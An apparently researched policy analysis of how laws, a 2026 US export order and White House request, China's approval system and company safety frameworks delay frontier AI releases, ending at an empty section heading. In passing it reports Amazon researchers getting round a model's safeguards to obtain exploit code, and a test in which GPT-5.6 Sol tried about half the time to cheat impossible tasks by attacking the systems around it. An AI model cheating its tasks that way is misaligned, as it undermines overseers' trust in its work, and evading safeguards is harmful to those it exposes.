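These delays also don't add up from one model to the next. If testing delayed every model by three weeks, the gaps between releases would stay the same, as long as the company kept training the next model in the meantime. The exception would be a fault serious enough to make the company retrain the model, which could take much longer than the test.

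### What opponents of SB 1047 expected

California nearly enacted a much stricter law, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required a safety protocol before training began and the ability to shut a model down. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would also have required risk assessments and safeguards, subject to outside audit, before release, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Unlike anything in SB 53, an audit or a dispute over what counts as "unreasonable" could have delayed a release.

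Opponents of the bill warned of harm to innovation more often than they estimated a delay. OpenAI argued in a letter in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, but did not estimate how long it might delay a model's release. Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* objected mainly that the bill was premature. It argued that policymakers would probably have 6 to 18 months to respond once models began to look dangerous, and that a law written then would be based on better evidence.

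The record shows no general slowdown under the laws that passed. The GovAI study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays. SB 53 took effect in January, and OpenAI alone has launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 since then. Work on safeguards delayed Astra. OpenAI's framework already required the company to finish that work, but SB 53 penalizes companies that break their own frameworks, which may have given OpenAI another reason to finish it.

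The laws that passed lack the audits and the prohibition that opponents of SB 1047 objected to, so this record doesn't show that those opponents were wrong. A closer test may come from Illinois, where legislators approved a bill in 2026 (S.B. 315) that requires outside evaluation. CSIS found that this requirement stayed in the Illinois bill after industry opposition had helped remove it from New York's law.

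## US government requests and orders to hold back models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice kept the public from using a leading AI model. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Fable 5's users lost access for 19 days. Two weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved, and the public got the model 13 days after those customers did. The two waits were similar in length, although only the order to Anthropic was legally binding.

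### The move towards testing in May

The Trump administration took office opposed to Biden-era oversight of AI. It renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and dismissed the founding director, as Jordamøn (2026) recounts in *LLMs on Lockdown*. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for national security risks.

The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April. Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities fast enough to alarm security officials, although Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had in mind a system like drug approval, in which an advanced model would reach the public only after passing safety tests.

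On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it reported completing more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. A multi-agency task force under CAISI would run the new tests, which would look for demonstrable risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The government did not disclose what it would do if a model tested badly, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

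Government testing doesn't have to delay a launch for long. CAISI had only about a week to test each of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. An approval requirement like the one Hassett described could have caused much longer delays, because developers would have had to wait for a decision, however long it took.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump settled on a voluntary system. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier, worried that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge, as PBS News reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a review that would work as follows:

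1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and use.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
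4. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it chooses.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports generally described them as the period before public release. It sets no length for the partners' early access. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and then its partners another 13, as with GPT-5.6, would therefore reach general release 43 days after the review began. The delay would be shorter if the developer was still finishing the product during those weeks.

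The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing them. But this does not affect agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

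On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the models for all foreign nationals. Anyone supplying the models to them would need a licence. The controls covered "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so a French engineer working in California lost access along with users in France.

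American citizens could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic suspended access for all users. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

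Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem was minor, but the comparison still seriously weakens the case for the order, because withdrawing Fable could do little to stop attackers from getting help that other models already gave. The company trained a new classifier anyway, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

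The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and Fable, which had been on the market for three days, was unavailable for 19. Press accounts put the interruption at two to three weeks. Customers who used Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer, and Anthropic gave no date for their access.

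The government approved Mythos's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, 14 days after the order. Foreign partners still lacked access when the controls ended, and Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over when to readmit them. The government thus kept some influence over access even after a licence was "no longer required", a phrase from the letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

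Anthropic received the order even though its models had been tested before launch. According to Quartz (2026), the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute were among those that had spent thousands of hours attacking the models' safeguards before 9 June, and none found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Amazon's technique was much narrower. A developer can therefore pass a government review and still be ordered to hold back its model a few days later over a smaller flaw.

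### The 13-day wait for GPT-5.6

On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

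OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 partners and released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July:

9 July − 26 June = 13 days

The delay was close to the couple of weeks that OpenAI seems to have expected, according to *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). It was also nearly a quarter of the eight weeks between GPT-5.6's general release and the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

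The 13 days are an estimate of the delay, since OpenAI never published the date on which it would otherwise have released the model to everyone. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview because of the request. It also cited the model's greater capabilities, and uncertainty about how people might use them, as reasons for a phased release, so some of the 13 days might have passed without any request. On the other hand, OpenAI showed the government its plans before the preview, and those talks could have delayed the preview itself.

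OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. The government therefore asked for tighter limits than one would expect from OpenAI's rating alone.

| Model | Government action | US users' wait | Foreign users' wait |
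|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Binding export order | 19 days | 19 days |
| Mythos 5, selected partners only | Binding export order | 14 days for the first to regain access | At least 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Non-binding request | About 13 days | About 13 days |

GovAI's method for Europe would show no delay for Fable or GPT-5.6, because Americans waited just as long.

### How a voluntary request holds back a launch

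OpenAI first showed officials its release plans and the models' capabilities. After the White House offices made their request, the company gave the government the names of its preview partners. CAISI then ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

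Anthropic has since made the government a similar promise for any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials will get early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers will work alongside the government's testers. The company has also offered computing capacity for government research. Testing safeguards can delay a release more than testing capabilities, because if testers find a weakness in a classifier, the government can ask the company to fix it before launch.

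CAISI runs tests but has no authority of its own to stop a release. The White House made the request in the GPT-5.6 case, and the NSA decides which models the June order covers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the end of the restrictions cited a source who said the administration had given OpenAI approval on 7 July. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies".

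The official was right about the June order, which created no power to refuse a release. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as "voluntary in form". But OpenAI may not have felt free to ignore the request. A source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said Washington had cautioned the company against releasing the model without approval. The Commerce Department had shut down access to a competitor's best models less than two weeks earlier, and could have issued a similar order against GPT-5.6.

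The administration also has influence over AI companies as a customer. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its safeguards for military use, so OpenAI could see that it might lose business in a dispute with the government. OpenAI also saw advantages in cooperating. It called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" and hoped to help design the permanent process.

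Export controls are the stronger tool, but they are badly suited to governing releases because they apply to foreign nationals. They stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans under the same order, so only foreigners would face a delay.

Such an order could also restrict the developer's own use of the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that a company may be making a deemed export when a foreign employee uses a controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so an order that lasted months could slow research on the next model as well as sales of the current one, unless the department granted licences for those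 staff.

### An unpublished framework and the releases that followed

The administration finished designing its review process by the August deadline and met with companies about it on 4 August, but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the capability threshold for covered models is classified. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

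Parts of the framework, which excludes open models, leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that several administration officials would share the review, with no single office in charge, and that the document did not clearly define a national security risk. Such vague terms make a review's length hard to predict, so a company must either start early or leave slack in its launch plan. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefings would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms.

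Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published start and end dates for a government review of the models they released next. Their launches varied:

- Anthropic made Fable 5.1 available to everyone on the day it announced the model, at the start of September.
- Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to admit others, including foreign partners, "as quickly as possible".
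- GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself had delayed for extra safety work, came out in stages from 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes internal and external testing but does not mention a government review.

The government probably tested Fable 5.1 before launch, since Anthropic had promised it early access. OpenAI may well have submitted Astra too, since it had wanted a "repeatable process". If so, the reviews were short enough, or started early enough, to leave no visible gap like the one in June. A full 30-day review would have fit in the eight weeks between GPT-5.6 and Astra, but it would have taken up more than half of that time.

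Foreign organisations that want Mythos have waited longest. More than eleven weeks after the export order, the newest version was still available only to American users. By then the earlier models needed no licence, so this delay appears to come from an understanding between Anthropic and the government. At the end of September the administration chose to keep relying on self-regulation, in an accord with six companies (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

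### Arguments over the delays

The administration's main argument for staggered access is that it gives defenders a head start. By the time of the export order, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). Organisations need time to fix that many flaws, and a preview lets them start before attackers can use the same model. A preview also limits the damage if testers find a weakness in the safeguards. Altman accepted part of this argument, writing that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", according to teiss's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*.

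Altman said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI added that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and everyone else. The preview had about 20 partners, so most of the organisations that might have used GPT-5.6 to fix their software couldn't. The order against Anthropic was harder to defend on these grounds, because for two weeks even the partners Anthropic had selected to find and repair vulnerabilities couldn't use Mythos 5.

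Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or an extreme view of national security, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible". Anthropic restored the model within three weeks. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so the withdrawal seems to have added little safety.

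People who otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the government's secrecy. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in AI. Anthropic, which supports government testing, wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers. Such a law would strengthen the government's formal power to delay releases, but it would also give companies criteria to prepare for and let them challenge decisions.

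A staggered release also gives the developer and the government access to a model that the public can't use. Some of this access is deliberate, since officials need it to test the model, and the June order directs agencies to help public bodies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain advanced cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The developer's own use is harder to justify as a safety measure. The request to OpenAI restricted customers, and neither OpenAI nor the White House said anything to suggest that OpenAI's staff had to stop using GPT-5.6 to build the next model. If they kept using it, the public waited while development of frontier models continued at much the same pace.

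Axios reported that under the August framework, employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and detailed logs would record who used it. If those limits cover the developer's own researchers, a review could delay internal deployment by up to a month, and the company would lose some of the model's help with its research. Developers would then have a strong reason to keep reviews short or to stay out of a voluntary system.

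## How long mandatory approval takes where it exists

Unlike the United States and the EU, China requires companies to get a regulator's approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. Approval typically takes two to five months for a new Chinese model, but companies mostly release later versions of the same model without a new approval. For comparison, the US government takes about a year to review an ordinary new medicine. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a US law on frontier models. If a model passes its tests, either law would probably delay its release by zero to three months.

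### What Chinese developers file, and who tests the model

China's July 2023 rules for generative AI refer companies to an older procedure for recommendation algorithms, under which a company files its details within ten working days after it starts a service. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, set up a much more demanding procedure for models that the public can use. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, described this procedure in 2024, drawing on official documents and interviews with lawyers who had guided companies through it.

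The developer submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its data labellers follow, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A draft national standard from May 2024 lists 31 risks that these documents should address. According to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, the draft calls for 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate above 95% on questions the model ought to refuse. Provincial officials often want more. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommends 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

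The developer runs these tests itself and then gives the provincial regulator accounts for testing the model before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC uses outside contractors for this testing. If the testers dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and tries again. No company can formally fail, but some may repeat this process for a long time. The CAC publishes only the successes, so outsiders cannot count the companies that gave up or are still waiting.

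Scholars disagree about whether to call this a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many firms now only register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. In either case, a regulator can delay a launch by withholding acceptance.

Most of the testing concerns political content. An earlier technical document included an instruction for developers to watch for dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but the draft standard omits it. The Chinese figures are therefore better evidence of how long officials take to approve a model than of how long they would need to test it for catastrophic risks.

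### Approval times in China since 2023

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records up to November 2025. Registration typically took two to five months from filing for a newly developed model, and two to three months for a service that used an existing one. In 2024, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that the official tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

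The wait seems to have shortened, at least in Beijing. Officials there said in February 2026 that the average had fallen from four months to two after they began giving companies individual guidance, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Officials have an interest in reporting shorter waits, but local governments also have good reason to speed up approval. Many treat the number of locally filed models as a sign of success, and some pay for each one. Qian found that a district of Shanghai had raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000).

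Regulators also approve far more models than they once did:

- In the first six months they approved just over 40, or about seven a month, according to Zee Business' *China approves over 40 AI models for public use*.
- In 2025 they approved 446 services, or about 37 a month, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).
- By the end of February 2026 the total had reached 796, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Local offices had separately registered 481 applications built on models that already had approval.

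Approval delays a launch by less than the approval time, because companies can prepare the product while they wait. Qian notes that a developer must finish the model before submitting it, so the review can't overlap with training. If six weeks of product work remain at submission, an approval time of two to five months delays the launch by roughly 3 to 16 weeks. Writing the test questions and keyword lists could add to the delay if the company starts late.

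### Whether the rules held up China's leading models

Little in the registry suggests that approval has slowed the leading Chinese developers since their first filings. It lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are both covered by a single "DeepSeek" entry, and Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi each have one entry for their many versions. The draft standard calls for companies to repeat the security assessment after "important" updates, but doesn't define "important". Companies may have discussed some updates with regulators without any public record.

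New companies therefore face most of the delay, while an established developer can release several versions a year under an approval it already has. The system does not cover internal use, research or services offered abroad, and Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch overseas while they waited for approval at home. Chinese models could then reach users abroad before the public in China.

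Apple waited much longer. Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, came out in the United States in October 2024, according to Republic World's *Apple Intelligence China Launch Glitch*. It reached the EU in April 2025. For China, Apple agreed in February 2025 to use Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. The CAC listed the service as approved on 15 July 2026, along with six others for mobile devices, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). By then, Chinese customers had waited nearly 21 months longer than Americans, and 17 months had passed since the Alibaba deal.

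In 2024, a CAC official said that foreign companies would find approval "simple and straightforward" if they used an already approved Chinese model, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). Apple used such a model and still had to wait. iClarified, summarising the Financial Times, linked the wait to trade tensions with the United States. The CAC had by then approved more than 300 domestic models. The case shows that a government can use its approval power for purposes unrelated to the product, and that this can delay approval for far longer than the tests take.

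In 2026, China added another registration requirement for companies that publish their models' weights or license them for use abroad. Use through websites, apps and programming interfaces is exempt. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration by 22 October, days after the government proposed export controls on AI technology. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reports that an account linked to state television said AI companies could carry on selling "as usual". The speed of these two clearances suggests that the delay is short for prominent companies, although neither company disclosed when it had applied.

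### A year for a medicine, five for an aircraft

American drug approval has a much longer record. Around 1990, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically approved a new drug more than two years after the company applied. A 1992 law allowed the agency to charge applicants fees to hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. A decade later, the typical wait for an ordinary new drug was a little over a year.

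The FDA now aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For a drug with a new active ingredient, that period starts after an initial 60-day check, so the company waits about twelve months for a standard review or eight for a priority one. If the agency turns the drug down, the company can resubmit it, and the target for the new review is two or six months, depending on how much has changed.

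Hiring more staff seems to have sped up approvals more than the deadlines or the fees themselves did. The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the number of reviewers largely explained the faster approvals, whether fees or taxes funded those reviewers. A government that required approval of AI models without hiring enough testers could expect waits like those of 1990.

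The official review is also a small part of the time a medicine takes to get approved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the whole regulatory pipeline for a drug at seven to eight years. A twelve-month review is about an eighth of that, and clinical trials take most of the rest. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) similarly argues that the main burden of such a system is the experiments a company must complete before the agency decides. It adds that a company tests more than it otherwise would when the regulator's standard is higher than its own. For AI, the required tests could therefore delay release more than the agency's review of the results.

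Aircraft approval takes longer still. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017, though it spent much of that time designing and building the aircraft. After two crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Those 20 months probably cost airlines that already owned the aircraft more than the wait for certification did. Businesses that depend on an AI model could face similar losses if a regulator had the power to withdraw it and did so.

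### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

A year-long review would make little sense for an AI model that its developer replaces every two or three months, because the developer could finish four to six newer models before the agency approved the first. A drug company can tolerate a year's wait because a patent protects its sales for years afterwards, but a frontier model may lose much of its value once a better one appears.

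A developer can also retrain an AI model, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards after approval, whereas an approved drug remains the same molecule. Requiring a new review for every change would multiply the delays, but requiring none would soon leave the approval out of date. China's registry comes close to requiring none, at least in its written rules.

Drug reviewers also know what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which has established measurements and statistics. Nobody has comparable tests for whether a model might escape its developer's control. Without a settled test, reviewers can't easily tell when they have done enough, so a review could continue indefinitely or end at whatever date the law sets. Carpenter and Ezell think governments would need to experiment and learn before copying the FDA, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible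 for AI.

### Anthropic's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposed regulating frontier AI models like aircraft. He argued that outside experts should test the models and that government should be able to have a release "blocked or reversed" if a model is unsafe. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

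The *Advanced AI Framework*, the detailed plan that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, is less like aircraft certification than this suggests, because it does not make each release wait for an official decision. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would regularly review the latest one.

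Under options Anthropic offers, an agency could seek fines, bar a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One version would require the agency to go to court. The agency could act after finding any of four violations: missing reports or evaluations, an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, an evaluator who had too little time or access, or a deployed model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

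This plan would therefore impose no fixed wait on developers that complied. It would delay developers that broke the rules, usually when they released their next model. If the violation was a missing evaluation and the evaluator needed 20 business days, an example given in the EU's Code of Practice, the next release could be about four weeks late. The third violation could affect compliant companies too, since giving UK testers three working days, as with Claude Opus 4.6, might no longer be enough.

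### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI has proposed that the most capable models be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the proposal and analyses it clause by clause. The proposal does not set a deadline for an evaluation or specify how large a change to a model would require a new one.

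If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the deadline is the longest delay the law could impose, however few testers CAISI had. Khan's main objection is that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. With a 30-day deadline and one 30-day extension, for example, the maximum delay would be 60 days.

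CAISI might receive models faster than it can test them. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a leading model every two to three months, CAISI would receive 20 to 30 a year. A single team taking 30 days over each could finish 12, leaving 8 to 18 in the queue after a year. If every model needed approval, the last in line would wait 8 to 18 months. Under OpenAI's plan, that model would be released untested after 30 days. Two or three teams could keep up. Khan says a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and thinks experts would be harder for it to get than computing capacity.

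### The delay each proposal implies

Neither company specifies how long a review takes, but the June executive order gives a plausible range. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, reportedly cut from 90 after lobbying. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, which is shorter than either limit.

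The table also includes a law stricter than Anthropic's detailed plan, because Congress could read Amodei's essay as calling for approval before every release. The table assumes that a developer whose model fails review needs two weeks to repair it, and that the second review takes as long as the first. Two weeks is a reasonable guess for fixing a weak safeguard, given that the order against Fable 5 ended after 18 days. A model that needed retraining would take much longer. In the last column, six weeks of product work start on the same day as the review.

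| Law | Delay if no other work remains | Delay with six weeks of product work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan, 30-day deadline | Up to 30 days | None |
| OpenAI's plan, 90-day deadline | Up to 90 days | Up to 48 days |
| Anthropic's plan, no violation | None | None |
| Approval before each release, 30-day review, passed first time | 30 days | None |
| The same, failed once | 74 days | 32 days |
| Approval before each release, 90-day review, failed once | 194 days | 152 days |

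For the stricter law, the average delay depends on how often models fail. If a review takes *r* days, a repair takes *f* days and each submission has a probability *p* of failing, the average time to approval is

(*r* + *pf*) ÷ (1 − *p*).

If a review takes 30 days, a repair takes 14, and a model has a one-in-four chance of failing each review, approval takes about 45 days on average. Shorter second reviews, like the FDA's, would reduce that. The power to refuse a model adds only about 15 days to the average in this example, because most models pass. But it makes much longer delays possible, since the agency never has to approve a model.

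### Wide use and dangerous capability

Some AI forecasters expect regulation to delay the wide use of AI much more than it delays AI that could cause a catastrophe. They think most of the economy might still not be automated when such a system arrives, even if existing models could have automated it.

Approval rules mostly fit this view. China's registration applies to public services, not to research or internal use. OpenAI's evaluation would come before public release. Under Anthropic's plan, reports would cover risks from internal use, but staff would not have to wait to use a model. Rules for particular industries can cause far longer delays. A medicine designed with AI could still need seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, compared with one to three months for the model that designed it. Amodei worries more that regulators will slow these uses of AI than that they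 will overlook the risks.

The view is weaker for dangers that depend on public access. A criminal who needs a frontier model to attack a hospital's computers can't use one that only its developer has, unless somebody steals it. Delaying release gives defenders more time to prepare for such misuse, but it does little to protect against a model that escapes control inside the company, which could happen before the review begins.

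Late release could also slow capability gains indirectly by postponing the revenue that pays for the next training run, though a month's delay seems unlikely to matter much to companies that can borrow. Taxes or limits on computing hardware would have a more direct effect. If a tax doubled the price of AI chips, the same budget would buy half as many. But if improvements in hardware and algorithms together double effective computing power each year, developers would make up the loss in about a year, and progress would then continue at its old rate.

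Legislation could also restrict development before there is a finished model to approve. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for a federal law, one of which is testing and auditing. Two others would apply at this earlier stage: speed limits on AI that improves itself and a slower pace for the whole frontier.

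## Company safety frameworks and decisions to hold back a release

Where no government has to approve a model, the developer's leadership decides whether it is safe enough to release. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each withheld at least one leading model from the public on safety grounds. The best-documented case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to launch in October and cancelled in late September. Customers got a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 to 47 days after the cancelled one was due. Safety frameworks shaped some of these decisions, but they still allow a company's leadership to proceed. Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework has contained no firm promise to pause.

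### How a test result becomes a release decision

Under most frameworks, the company defines a capability threshold, tests whether a model has crossed it, checks whether its safeguards are adequate, and then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 shows how this process can affect a launch date.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model has "Critical" capability in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a goal.

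On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This doubt alone led the company to tighten its security controls and pause any internal work with the model that didn't meet them.

Confirming the result took longer, partly because an existing test had become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have learned about those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra scored 39% on the new version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Experts also watched Astra break out of a hardened browser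 and gain full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the model met the threshold.

The company then needed safeguards against criminals misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. On tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this about half the time and Astra never did.

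OpenAI judged that these and other protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard its framework sets for release. This standard is vaguer than the capability threshold, which is fairly specific. OpenAI has not set a refusal rate that a model must reach, so the decision rests on the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive.

Astra was still unreleased on 7 August and reached its first customers on 3 September, so the cyber finding delayed it by at most 27 days. The actual delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time to finish the product anyway. The formal decision on the threshold came only two days before launch and could have added little delay, since work on the safeguards had started weeks earlier. A separate two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident may have delayed the model further.

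### What other companies have promised

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development, but they weren't all the same companies:

- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had both.
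- xAI, Amazon and the South Korean company Naver had conditions for halting deployment only.
- NVIDIA and the coding company Magic had conditions for halting development only.
- Cohere, a Canadian developer, had neither.

xAI could therefore follow its framework to the letter, hold a model back from customers and continue to develop it. Meta's framework is stricter on paper. It commits the company to stop development if a model reaches the "critical" risk threshold and Meta can't reduce the danger.

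The frameworks also differ in how they measure capability. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft uses written descriptions and leaves more to its assessors' judgment. A numerical threshold makes it harder for executives to argue that a model hasn't crossed it. But benchmarks can become too easy within months, as ExploitBench did. A company that relies on an outdated benchmark may hold back a model unnecessarily or miss a real danger.

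A safety framework delays a release only if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards for that threshold are ready. GPT-5.6 Sol was only at the "High" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI already had safeguards for that level from a model it released in February. OpenAI therefore had little reason under its framework for the 13-day wait that the White House requested.

### Clauses that let a company proceed

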